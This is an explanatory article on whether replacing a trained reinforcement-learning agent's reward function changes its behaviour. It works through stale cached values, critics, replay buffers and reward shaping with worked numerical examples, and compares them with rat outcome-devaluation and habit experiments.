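# Does replacing an agent's reward function redirect its behaviour? Stale values, habits and successor features

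## What does an agent store besides its reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a way of building systems that learn by trial and error. The learner, called the *agent*, takes an action, receives a number rating what just happened, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals and people learn from food, money or pain.

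Suppose engineers have trained a warehouse robot this way to fetch parcels. It earned 10 points for picking up a parcel at the rack and 1 point for docking at the charging station, and after some weeks of practice it heads for the rack from almost anywhere in the building. The engineers then swap the two rewards in the scoring rule, change nothing else, and switch the robot back on. Whether it now drives to the charging station depends on what it stored during those weeks and on whether it uses the scoring rule to choose its next move.

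### The parts of an agent

The scoring rule is the *reward function*. It assigns each state, action or outcome a number for how good it is right now. A *state* is the situation the agent is in (for the robot, its position, load and battery level), and an *action* is something it can do there. A *reward swap* replaces a trained agent's reward function and leaves its other learned parts unchanged. We assume the new function is exactly the one the engineers want, so the only question is whether the agent's behaviour comes to follow it.

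Most rewards arrive late. Turning left at a junction earns the robot nothing; the points come two moves later, at the rack. So the robot needs a longer-range quantity, the *value* of a state, which is the sum of the rewards it can expect from there onward, with later rewards counting for less:

Vπ(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here s is the starting state, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over random outcomes. The symbol π is the *policy*, the rule that turns a situation into an action. The definition includes the policy because the rewards the robot can expect depend on how it will behave. The value of an action is the same sum with that action as the first move.

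The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for using a γ below 1. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends, and it favours speed. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and for 0.84 if it needs 17. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

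The robot has a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and is at a junction where left leads to a parcel on the third move and right leads to the charging station on the second. Under the old reward function, left has a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and right has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under the new one, the correct values are 0.81 for left and 9 for right.

A trained agent can store what it has learned in several forms. A *critic* holds estimates of value, here the entries 8.1 and 0.9 for the two turns at the junction. An *actor*, often a neural network, holds the policy. It may contain no value estimates, only a tendency to turn left at this junction 95 times in 100. A *world model* predicts what follows from each action, here that turning left leads to the aisle, then the rack, then a parcel.

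Few agents have all of these. A table in *Reinforcement Learning* sorts common methods by the functions they learn. Q-learning stores action values and uses them to choose actions. REINFORCE stores only a policy. A2C, DDPG and soft actor-critic store both a policy and a critic, and model-based methods learn to predict the next state. The table doesn't list the reward function for any method, although the overview adds that model-based methods estimate it too.

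That gap in the table follows from the usual formal set-up, in which the environment sends the reward and the agent receives only the number. So for many agents, the reward function that engineers rewrite is outside the agent. Some agents learn their own estimate of the reward function from experience. Rewriting the original leaves this estimate unchanged until somebody overwrites it or the agent corrects it through further experience.

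### Looking a value up and working it out

An agent can look up a value or work it out. A *cached value* is one the agent stored from past experience and looks up when it has to choose. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes caching as tying an action or a situation to a single number that sums up its long-run future. Looking up this number takes little computation, but the number doesn't record which outcomes it summarises. The robot's 8.1 for turning left doesn't refer to parcels, and a single reward of 9 on the second move would give the same value.

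This is why a cached value cannot simply be corrected after a reward swap. Drummond and Niv point out in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that the agent cannot remove the changed portion from the total because it never stored the breakdown. The 8.1 is now a *stale value*, one that still reflects the old reward function.

The agent works out a computed value at the moment of choice. It runs its world model forward (left, aisle, rack, parcel), applies the reward function to each predicted step, and adds up the discounted results. With the new reward function, the same calculation gives 0.81 for left and 9 for right, so the robot turns right on its first try. This calculation takes time and memory, and as Daw and colleagues note, deep searches are also prone to error.

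Choosing from cached values or stored tendencies is *model-free*, and choosing by computing consequences with a world model is *model-based*. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, illustrate the difference with the drive home from work. A habitual driver takes the ingrained route even when someone has asked for toilet paper, while a planner remembers the errand and works out a route past the shop. If a road closes, the planner changes that part of the map, and everything computed from the map changes too. The model-free learner, they write, must relearn its entire set of cached values. That claim is slightly too strong for a reward swap, because values that don't depend on parcels or dockings stay correct, but the robot has no record of which values those are.

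An agent that has a world model may still choose actions by looking up stored values. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) distinguishes two ways of using a model. In decision-time planning, the agent unrolls the model from its current state, compares the results, acts, and usually discards the results. In background planning, it uses the model beforehand to improve stored value estimates for many states, and may then only look up those estimates when it has to act. A robot that did all its planning last night under the old reward function still has a stale value of 8.1 when it reaches the junction this morning.

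Even agents that plan at decision time commonly also use stored value estimates, which can be stale. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, among these planners, and describes them as weighing possible futures using both their knowledge of the effects of actions and their current value estimates.

### Consulted in choosing, or used only in training

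The rest of the subject depends on when an agent uses its reward function. Some agents use it when they choose an action. The planning robot, for example, scores each candidate route with its reward function before it moves. Other agents use the function only during training, when it scores their experience to shape a policy. After training, they choose actions using the policy alone.

A trained-only agent's policy can be written as π(a|s; θ), the probability of action a in state s given the network's parameters θ. The reward doesn't appear in this expression. It affects the policy only through the learning step, which takes the old parameters and the latest state, action and reward, and returns new parameters. Once the engineers switch off the learning step, θ stays constant, and so does the probability of every action in every state, whatever the reward function now assigns to them. If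 they raised the reward for docking to a million points, the robot would still turn left as often as before, and only its score would change. A frozen critic has the same effect, because an agent that picks the action with the largest stored value will keep picking it as long as the stored values stay the same.

*Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a 2019 talk, illustrates this point with a maze. Engineers train an agent to find the exit door, which is red in every training maze. They then freeze the policy and move the agent to mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent might still find the door, twitch and walk into walls, or travel competently to the red objects. The essay is about what goal, if any, such a policy has acquired. But in all three cases, changing the reward function in the new mazes, for example by doubling the reward for blue doors, would not change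 the agent's behaviour, because its policy is frozen.

From this the essay concludes that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, since a policy cannot pursue something it has no access to. The essay adds "standardly, at least", and the argument needs that qualification. It is sound for a policy that maps situations directly to actions, but it does not apply to a planner that evaluates each imagined future with an explicit reward function, because such a planner has access to the function.

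*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) makes a similar but broader claim that agents have no "goal box" into which a designer could write a command, and that they mostly learn their goals through training. This seems right for agents that run on a finished policy, but a planner with a replaceable reward function has something quite close to a goal box. A *goal-conditioned* policy, written π(a|s, g) in *Reinforcement Learning*, has a more limited version, since it takes a description of the goal, g, as a second input alongside the state. Given a different g, it may act differently with no further learning, provided that training prepared it for goals of that sort. Because the policy responds to this description, rewriting the reward function without changing g would have no effect.

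Most deployed language models fall on the trained-only side. A common way to train them uses a *reward model*, a separate network that scores answers and has often learned from people's comparisons between pairs of answers. The scores are used to adjust the language model's parameters. If the developer then releases the language model without the reward model, the policy, which takes in the text so far and outputs the next piece of text, runs alone. Users would notice no difference if someone later rewrote or deleted the reward model.

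Replacing the reward function has no effect on an agent with fixed parameters only if reward plays no part in how the agent chooses. Some systems keep a reward model after training, generate several candidate answers, and send the one with the highest score. Replacing that reward model changes how the system selects its very next answer, though only from the candidates that the old policy produces. Other agents receive their past rewards as an input, so a policy with fixed parameters can still respond to a run of low rewards.

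### Three meanings of "redirected"

If the engineers report that the new reward function redirected the robot, they may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that it redirected the robot *at once*, so that the robot follows the new rule on its first run after the swap, before it has collected any reward under that rule. A weaker claim is that the robot's behaviour changed to fit the new rule *after new experience*, as it went on learning. The weakest is that its behaviour changed *only where the robot gathered new experience*. For example, a robot that works on the ground floor after the swap may drive to the charging station there but still set off for the parcels when somebody carries it upstairs.

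Telling the first meaning from the second takes care, because a robot that learns fast can look as if it needed no learning. In animal experiments, researchers lower the value of a food after training, then test the animal without delivering any food, so that it can't learn about the outcome during the test. They call an action a *habit* if it persists in this test and *goal-directed* if it drops away. The same precaution works for machines, where researchers can switch learning off and observe the first choice.

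Whether the second or the third meaning applies can depend on the details of the swap. The robot at the junction always takes the turn with the higher stored value. Under the rewritten rule, its trips to the rack earn less than the critic predicts, so the stored value for left sinks from 8.1 toward 0.81. Once it falls below the 0.9 stored for right, the robot tries the other turn and finds the 10 points. Suppose the engineers instead leave parcels at 10 and raise docking from 1 to 100. Turning right is now worth 90, but trips to the rack still earn exactly what the critic predicts, so no stored value changes and the robot never turns right. Engineers usually guard against this by building in some random moves. A robot that picks randomly between the two turns one time in ten would go right about one time in twenty. This helps only at junctions the robot still visits.

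Swapping the reward function also tests nothing if the best action in every state stays the same, which can happen even when every reward changes. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard case, potential-based shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. The added terms cancel over a sequence of moves, except for a constant that depends on the starting state. An agent with stale values would pass such a test, because in any given state its values are wrong by the same amount for every action. A useful test has to observe the agent in a state where the best action differs between the old and new reward functions.

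## What happens to the critic and the policy when the reward function is replaced?

An agent that acts from stored values does not respond to a new reward function until it learns from the new rewards. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a team of three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks. A language model turned an operator's instructions into weights for a bonus added to the agents' basic reward. The researchers froze the agents' value network and gave ten new instructions, some asking for speed and others for safety. The reward totals changed each time, but the agents covered the landmarks in 85 per cent of episodes under every instruction, and their collision rate stayed the same.

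Once learning is on, the stored values begin to change. What the agent tries determines how fast they change and whether the right ones change at all.

### Relearning a single value

Most critics learn by the *temporal-difference update*. After each move, the agent compares the value it had stored with a fresher estimate, and shifts the stored value part of the way towards it:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

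Q(s,a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward just received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The expression in square brackets is the *prediction error*. The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the agent corrects on each try. The term γQ(s′,a′) is an estimate, and using it in place of the rewards that actually follow is called *bootstrapping*.

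Take two options that each end the task at once, so that nothing follows and the bracket shrinks to r − Q. Option A has been paying 4 and option B pays 2, and the critic has both numbers right. Then the engineers swap the reward function and A pays 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first disappointing try moves the estimate for A from 4 to 3.7, the second moves it to 3.43, and after n tries it stands at

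1 + 3(0.9)ⁿ

A's estimate is 2.05 after ten tries and 1.94 after eleven. An agent that always takes the option with the higher estimate therefore chooses A eleven more times before it switches to B.

A learning rate of 0.5 would cut this to two tries, but the estimate would jump with every unusually good or bad reward. Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, describe the same trade-off. The agent has to forget the old environment quickly, but it needs several noisy observations before it can trust what it has learned about the new one. Agents that average every reward they have received from an option adapt very slowly. If such an agent has tried A a thousand times at 4, it needs another 2,001 tries at 1 before the average drops below 2.

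The agent takes longer to adjust when the reward is further from the choice. Suppose A now leads into a corridor with the reward at the far end, and there is no discounting. On the first trial after the swap, the agent enters the corridor, finds its stored value still at 4, and registers no error for A. The corridor's own value drops to 3.7 only when the agent reaches the far end. The estimate for A starts to move on the second trial, and after n trials it is 1 + 3(0.9)ⁿ(1 + n/9). By trial 11 the corridor's value has fallen to 1.94 while A is still at 3.09, and A does not drop below B until trial 23. A second corridor raises the count to 34 and a third to 45. An agent that waited for the full sum of rewards before updating would need eleven trials at any distance, though in most tasks a long sum of rewards varies more from one trial to the next than a single reward does.

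### Losses show up by themselves, gains do not

In the reverse case, as with the warehouse robot when only the docking reward rises, A still gives a reward of 4, and the new reward function raises B's reward from 2 to 8. A greedy agent, one that always takes the option with the higher estimate, keeps choosing A and getting a reward that matches its estimate. It never tries B, so its estimate for B stays at 2 however long training lasts.

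Suppose instead that the agent picks B 5 per cent of the time. Each try moves its estimate of B a tenth of the way to 8, so after four tries the estimate is 8 − 6(0.9)⁴ = 4.06, just above A. Four tries take 80 trials on average, and about 5 per cent of runs need more than 150. The agent therefore takes roughly seven times as long to respond to a gain of 6 as it took to respond to a loss of 3. It also loses more reward while it does so, giving up 4 points on each of about 76 trials, compared with 1 point on each of eleven trials in the first case.

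As routes get longer, occasional random moves quickly become unlikely to reach the improved outcome. If that outcome lies three moves off the agent's usual path, and the agent makes each of those moves 5 per cent of the time, it gets there once in 8,000 attempts.

Designers also tend to reduce random moves as training goes on, which is sensible for a fixed task but slows the agent's response to a late change of reward. The Atari agents in *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) start by choosing every move at random, and after a million steps they choose only 1 per cent of moves that way. If our agent picked B only 1 per cent of the time, the wait would grow from 80 trials to 400.

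Jali and colleagues call the extra effort "exploring for change", because an action that is poor now may later become the best one. Their algorithm restarts at regular intervals, making every action equally likely and setting every stored value to zero. This erases stale values, but also those that were still correct. They designed the algorithm for environments that drift at unknown times. Engineers who replace a reward function know when the change happens, so they could restart the algorithm then, or at least raise its exploration rate.

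### The policy trails the critic

In an actor-critic agent, the reward changes the critic, which then changes the actor. Jali and colleagues have the critic learn on a faster timescale than the actor. At each step, their actor multiplies each action's probability by exp(βQ), where β is the actor's step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two actions, A and B, this multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(β[Q(A) − Q(B)]).

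Suppose the policy starts with a 95 per cent probability of choosing A (odds of 19 to 1) and β is 0.1. The reward for A drops from 4 to 1, and for simplicity the critic's estimate for A falls exactly as before, as if A were tried once per trial. At first the critic still ranks A above B, so the actor keeps strengthening A after the swap, and the probability of A rises to 98 per cent at trial 11. The critic's ranking then flips and the probability starts to fall. It returns to 95 per cent at trial 29 and reaches 50 per cent at trial 60, almost fifty trials after the critic first ranked B above A. Longer practice on the old task makes the initial preference for A stronger, so it takes longer to reverse. A policy that began at 99.9 per cent would need 100 trials to reach even odds.

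Common agents have a similar lag in their settings. The soft actor-critic agents of Lee and colleagues update the critic at every step with a learning rate of 0.001, and the policy at every second step with a rate of 0.0003. They also bootstrap from a slow copy of the critic, which moves half a per cent of the way towards the original at each step. This copy keeps learning stable but retains the old values a little longer.

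### A stale baseline and a stale bootstrap

A stale critic can affect the policy in two quite different ways, depending on what the agent uses it for. The policy gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters so as to earn more reward, is

∇J = Σₛ η(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) [ q(s,a) − b(s) ]

Here η(s) is how often the agent visits state s, and q(s,a) is the true value of an action under the current policy. The *baseline* b(s) is a number that depends on the state but not on the action. It is meant to reduce noise by comparing each result with what the agent expected. *Lecture 4* (2022), from a university reinforcement learning course, gives the critic's estimate of the state's value as the common choice.

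The baseline drops out of the average:

Σₐ ∇π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities sum to 1, so any changes in them sum to zero. The argument holds for any b(s), including one left over from the old reward function.

Suppose the policy picks A 95 per cent of the time, and the new reward is 1 for A and 2 for B. The state's value was 3.9 under the old rewards and is 1.05 under the new ones. A single parameter, the logarithm of the odds of picking A, controls the policy. Each try of A changes the parameter by 0.05 × (reward − baseline), and each try of B changes it by −0.95 × (reward − baseline). A negative change makes B more likely.

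| Baseline | Push after trying A | Push after trying B | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 (correct) | −0.0025 | −0.9025 | −0.0475 |
| 3.9 (stale) | −0.145 | +1.805 | −0.0475 |

The average update is the same with the stale baseline as with an up-to-date one, but individual updates can point the wrong way. With the stale baseline, every time the agent tries B, the better option, it becomes *less* likely to choose B again, because the reward of 2 is below the expected 3.9. The average still favours B because the agent tries A nineteen times as often, and each of those tries makes A less likely. The variance of the updates is almost five times as large with the stale baseline, so the policy may well drift the wrong way over a short stretch.

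Suppose the corridor is back between A and its payout, and the agent bootstraps. Instead of waiting for the 1 at the far end, it uses the critic's stored value for the corridor, which is still 4. The average push becomes 0.0475 × (4 − 2) = +0.095, which is twice as strong as the correct push and in the wrong direction, towards A. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because the error affects A but not B. Gathering more samples while the critic stays the same only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. The push reverses once the critic has relearned the corridor's value, which takes eleven visits.

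*Being Actor-Critic*, a set of lecture slides, reserves the name "actor-critic" for agents that bootstrap, quoting a textbook's explanation that only bootstrapping introduces bias. Many agents bootstrap only partly, adding up the real rewards of, say, 20 steps and using the critic's estimate for everything after that. The agent picks up a changed payout directly if it comes within those 20 steps, but if it comes later, the stale estimate still counts for 82 per cent of its full weight at a discount factor of 0.99.

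### Old rewards in the replay buffer

The updates described so far all use rewards from the new function. Many agents also learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past moves that they sample at random for training. Each entry records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. After a swap, the old entries still contain the old rewards, so the agent continues to train on the old reward function whenever it samples them.

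Suppose the buffer holds a million moves, each new entry replaces the oldest, and the agent keeps choosing A as often as before. A critic trained on random draws from the buffer ends up valuing each move at close to the average of its stored rewards. For A, that average starts at 4 and falls to 2 only when new entries fill two-thirds of the buffer, about 667,000 steps after the swap. With a buffer of 10,000 moves, this takes about 6,667 steps.

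*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar persistence in agents that learned a series of parking manoeuvres. The first switch, from perpendicular to diagonal parking, came after 500,000 steps. PPO, which learns only from fresh experience, soon lost the first manoeuvre. Soft actor-critic, with a buffer of a million entries, kept it for as long as the buffer held enough of the old samples, and the paper suggests the buffer as the reason. Keeping the old skill was useful in that study, but the same persistence is a problem when engineers replace a reward function to change an agent's behaviour.

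Emptying the replay buffer can help a great deal, judging by an experiment in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026). The experiment reversed the controls in the simple game Catch and compared DQN, which learns action values from a replay buffer, with another agent called Disco. On a score covering the whole period after the switch, Disco led by 0.516 when DQN kept its buffer, but DQN led by 0.315 when its buffer was cleared at the switch. The experiment changed the effects of actions, not the reward, but after either change the old entries describe a task that no longer exists. After a reward swap, however, clearing the buffer also discards accurate records of what each action led to. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) avoids this loss by storing the parts of the reward separately, so that the agent can re-score old experience with the current weights.

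Keddouri and colleagues report the largest drop in performance from stale entries. Their landmark-covering team succeeded in 74.4 per cent of episodes without any bonus, but in only 15.2 per cent when the language model reissued the bonus weights at every episode, even though the bonus was about a twentieth the size of the basic reward. The buffer held 5,000 episodes and each training batch drew 32 of them, so a single batch could mix rewards from up to 32 versions of the bonus, some of them thousands of episodes out of date.

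But the buffer can't be the whole explanation. When Keddouri and colleagues combined the three agents' values by simple addition and kept the rest of the set-up the same, constantly changing the weights lowered success only from 80.0 to 75.2 per cent. They list other causes, including a target that moves faster than the critic can follow, but they did not vary the size of the buffer to separate them. Another of their conditions is also relevant to an engineer who replaces a reward function once. In that condition, the weights changed only between long phases, and the agents reached 84.1 per cent, better than with no bonus.

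### A measured recovery

Lee and colleagues tested something much closer to a single swap of the reward function. They trained soft actor-critic agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, rewarding them for running forward for the first million steps and then for running backward. Eight training runs used ordinary rewards. Another eight used a method the researchers call reward inflation. Before storing each reward, they multiplied it by a factor that grew by 2 per cent every 100,000 steps. Older rewards kept their smaller factor, so recent experience weighed more in training.

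Both groups recovered. The group with inflation recovered faster over the first 200,000 steps, and later the two performed about equally well. Over the whole period after the switch, the runs with inflation scored higher (p = 0.044). This is weak evidence because each group had only eight runs. The inflation was also mild, as the factor had reached only about 1.22 by the time of the switch. Inflation tends to leave fewer units in the network permanently inactive, which might make relearning easier, but the authors say that the test does not establish this as the cause of the benefit.

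The ordinary runs are more informative about stale rewards. With the settings Lee and colleagues list, the buffer holds a million steps. At the switch it would have been full of rewards for running forward, and 200,000 steps later four-fifths of its entries would still have held those old rewards. Yet the agents were recovering by then, far sooner than the two-thirds rule for options A and B would suggest. This is probably because running backward takes the body through positions and speeds that the old data hardly cover, so few old rewards there conflict with the new ones. Options A and B share a single state, where old and new rewards conflict directly.

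Agents also recovered when *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* reversed the sign of the reward. All three agents, two versions of Disco and one A2C, ended close to the full score. Both experiments are easy in one important respect, because the old behaviour scores badly as soon as the reward reverses, which gives the agent a strong reason to try something else. Neither experiment measures how long an agent takes to discover a better option when its old behaviour still earns as much reward as before.

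### Swaps that leave the best action unchanged

Some reward changes make every stored value wrong but do no harm. If engineers multiply all rewards by the same positive number, every value is multiplied by that number too and the ranking of actions stays the same, as Lee and colleagues note for their inflation factor. A greedy agent with stale values therefore chooses the same actions as it would with updated ones. An agent that turns values into probabilities may change a little as its values are updated. If each probability is proportional to exp(Q), as is common, an agent that values action A at 4 and the other action at 2 chooses A 88 per cent of the time. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises those values to 40 and 20, which makes A practically certain.

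Adding the same amount to every reward is riskier. It is harmless if the task never ends or always lasts the same number of steps, but otherwise it can change whether finishing is worthwhile. An agent that loses 1 point for each step in a maze hurries to the exit. Adding 2 points to every step means it gains 1 point per step instead, so it earns more by wandering about.

Potential-based shaping, the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the earlier discussion of fair tests, also leaves the best policy alone, provided that Φ stays fixed. If Φ changes between two steps, the terms no longer cancel. Keddouri and colleagues derive what is left over at each intermediate state:

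γᵗ⁺¹[ Φₜ(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) ]

These remainders depend on the route the agent takes, so they can favour one policy over another. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) lists replay buffers and bootstrapped critics among the parts of modern agents that determine whether such guarantees still hold.

A single, permanent change of Φ is safe for a frozen agent but may not be for one that is still learning. A learning agent updates its values a few at a time, and a mixture of old and new values can rank actions wrongly even when each complete set ranks them correctly. Rescaling the rewards can cause a mild version of this problem. If the rewards for A and B are cut from 4 and 2 to 1 and 0.5, A is still twice as good. But a greedy learner lowers its estimate for A first, and after eleven tries this estimate falls below the stale 2 for B. The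 agent will choose B eleven times in all before both estimates are low enough for A to stay ahead.

With shaping and bootstrapping, the agent can get permanently stuck on the worse option. Suppose A leads through the corridor to a reward of 4, B gives a reward of 2 directly, and there is no discounting. The engineers add a shaping bonus with Φ = −6 in the corridor and 0 everywhere else. Entering the corridor now gives −6 and the far end gives 10, so A is still worth 4 in total. However, the critic still values the corridor at 4, when the correct value is 10. On the first trial, the agent therefore adds −6 and 4 and updates its estimate for A toward −2. The corridor's estimated value rises on later trials, but too slowly. After six trials the estimate for A has dropped to 1.87, so the greedy agent switches to B, receives the 2 it expects, and never tries A again.

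Keddouri and colleagues report a collapse that could have this kind of cause. They took a trained team that succeeded in 80 per cent of episodes, fixed the bonus weights to one of three new instructions, and trained it for another 5,000 episodes. Since the bonus was potential-based and no longer changed, the best policy should have stayed the same. Success fell to between 0 and 0.5 per cent under all three instructions. But they started from only one trained team and report no run that resumed training under the old weights, so restarting the training may have caused some or all of the drop.

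## What do animals do when a reward they have worked for loses its value?

Animals sometimes respond to a changed reward sooner than an artificial agent that acts from stored values. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press less once the food disgusts it, even if pressing has not delivered any of that food since. After different training, a rat will keep pressing for food it refuses to eat.

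Psychologists tell these cases apart with *outcome devaluation*, the closest equivalent in animals to replacing a reward function. It changes how much an outcome is worth to the animal without changing what the animal has learned about how to get it.

### The experiment, step by step

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, set the pattern for most later work. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of pellet, either sugar or grain, and gave them the other type free. They then took the lever away and let the rats eat one type of pellet before making them ill, repeating this until the rats refused that type. Finally, they brought back the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

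| Stage | Experimental group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Lever earns sugar, grain comes free | Lever earns sugar, grain comes free |
| Devaluation | Illness follows sugar | Illness follows grain |
| Test | Lever present, no food | Lever present, no food |

Rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats that had developed an aversion to the free pellets. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food from the experiment, so neither general sickness nor a dislike of the place can explain the difference. A follow-up test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The result was the same whether the rats received the two foods on separate days, as in the first experiment, or alternately within each session, as in the second.

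Researchers can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat as much of it as it wants shortly before the test. A rat full of sugar pellets has little desire for more, though it may still work for something else.

Withholding the food during the test matters because relearning can be quick. Suppose a rat stores only a value for pressing, which starts at 4. The pellet is now worth −4 to it, and its learning rate is 0.1. If pressing still delivered pellets, the stored value after n pellets would be −4 + 8(0.9)ⁿ, which falls below zero by the seventh pellet. Over a session with dozens of pellets, this rat would look as if it had understood the consequences of pressing all along.

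When no food comes, the stored value falls to 4(0.9)ⁿ after n presses, whichever pellet the rat has learned to dislike. Rats in both groups therefore slow down, and any difference between the groups must come from what they knew before the test. In the lecture slides for *Multiple decision making systems in the brain*, Daw calls this the important and confusing point of the design. Unlike a frozen network, the rats are still learning during the test, and the control group accounts for this.

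The 1981 result is hard to explain if rats store only values for actions. Both groups would then have had the same stored value for pressing, because the lever was absent while the food was losing its value. The experimental rats must have known that pressing produced that particular pellet and combined this with their new dislike of it. In terms of the three meanings of "redirected", the change of reward redirected them at once. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, note that later researchers found the same effect in monkeys and people.

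### Longer training can make the rat less flexible

Adams followed this up in 1982 by varying how long the rats trained. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) summarises this line of work as showing that rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing for it after extensive training. Daw shows the same pattern in data that Holland published in 2004. After moderate training, the rats made fewer presses per minute for a devalued food than for a valued one, but after extensive training the difference disappeared.

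After extensive training, pressing the lever has become a habit. The rat still dislikes the food and may leave it uneaten, but the dislike no longer affects how much it presses. The rat resembles an agent with stale values, because it stops only after experiencing the unwanted food as a result of pressing.

Smooth, rapid performance is not a reliable sign that an action has become a habit. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) found that rats' pressing became insensitive to devaluation before it became highly uniform. Habits are also not always permanent. A surprising reward, or an unexpected feeding just before the test, can make a rat's pressing depend on the food's value again.

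The test also has a statistical weakness. Poppy Watson, in a chapter of Vandaele's *Habits* (2024), points out that researchers usually infer a habit from a null result, when they find no difference in responding for valued and devalued outcomes. A small sample or weak devaluation can also produce a null result. Weak devaluation is less of a concern in rats that visibly refuse the food than in people who have eaten a lot of crisps.

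### Schedules, delays and choice

Training doesn't have to be especially long to produce habits. Perez and Dickinson cite three studies from before 1981 that looked for a devaluation effect in rats and found none. All three used *interval schedules*, in which food becomes available after an unpredictable wait and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson used a *ratio schedule*, in which every press has the same chance of producing food.

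In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared ratio and interval schedules. They matched rats so that a press was equally likely to produce food under either schedule, then devalued the food. The ratio-trained rats pressed less, but the interval-trained rats did not. The result was the same when the researchers instead matched the amount of food per minute.

One explanation is that an interval schedule gives the rat little evidence that its pressing affects how much food it gets. Suppose one press in twenty earns a pellet on a ratio schedule. A rat that presses 60 times a minute then earns 3 pellets a minute, and one that presses 30 times earns 1.5. On an interval schedule with an average wait of 30 seconds, a rat that makes 60 evenly spaced presses a minute earns about 1.97 pellets and one that makes 30 earns about 1.94, so halving the rate of pressing reduces the rat's food by less than 2 per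 cent.

Dickinson proposed in 1985 that this also explains the effect of long training. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens to its food supply when it presses less. On this view, habits form when an animal doesn't experience a correlation between effort and reward, and practice matters only because it tends to remove that experience.

In 2019, Garr, Bushra and colleagues tested whether the correlation between rates of pressing and food delivery determines if behaviour becomes habitual. They trained groups of rats on interval schedules that differed in how closely the two rates were correlated. All the groups remained goal-directed, which counts against the correlation as the deciding factor and shows that interval schedules do not always produce habits.

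A choice between two outcomes seems to protect against habits. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) gave one group of rats two levers, one for grain pellets and one for a sugar solution, both on interval schedules. A second group had a single lever that earned one of these foods on the same kind of schedule, and received the other food without having to press. After devaluation, the first group cut back on the lever whose food they no longer wanted. The second group pressed just as much whichever food the researchers had devalued.

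Perez and Dickinson report that the rats trained with two levers still responded to devaluation when only one lever was present at the test. They did not need an attractive alternative present to stop pressing, so their training must have changed what they knew or how they used that knowledge. Choice has a similar effect in people when the rewards are film clips.

Delaying a reward during training can make animals less sensitive to its later loss of value. In an experiment by Urcelay and Jonkman (2019), rats that had received food immediately after pressing a lever pressed less once the food was devalued, but rats trained with a 20-second delay showed no such reduction. Predicting whether a trained animal will respond to a change of reward therefore requires knowing its training history, including what other actions were available and how soon the rewards came.

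### What damage to the striatum reveals

Rats that press a lever out of habit and rats that press it to get food behave alike until the food loses its value. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine distinguished the two kinds of behaviour by damaging different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. The outer part, the *dorsolateral striatum*, receives much of its input from sensory and motor areas of the cortex, while the inner part, the *dorsomedial striatum*, receives input from frontal areas involved in more complex associations.

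Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe studies from 2004 and 2005 in which rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remained goal-directed even after extended training. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum became habitual after an amount of training that leaves healthy rats sensitive to devaluation. Daw adds that rats with dorsolateral damage learn to press the lever normally.

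Rats with damage to either system still learn normally, which suggests that either one is enough while the reward stays the same. Only a change in the reward reveals which system controls the rat's behaviour. Rats without the habit system respond to the change at once, while rats with a damaged goal-directed system have to relearn.

*Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* (2012) cites work in which Faure and colleagues prevented habits without destroying the outer region, by disrupting its supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward.

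Two areas of the rat's frontal cortex show a similar division. Dolan and Dayan report that, whether training is short or long, damage to the *prelimbic* area makes rats insensitive to the food's value, while damage to the *infralimbic* area keeps them sensitive to it. Temporarily silencing the infralimbic area also interferes with habits. This fits the view that a well-trained rat still knows what the lever produces, even though habit has taken control.

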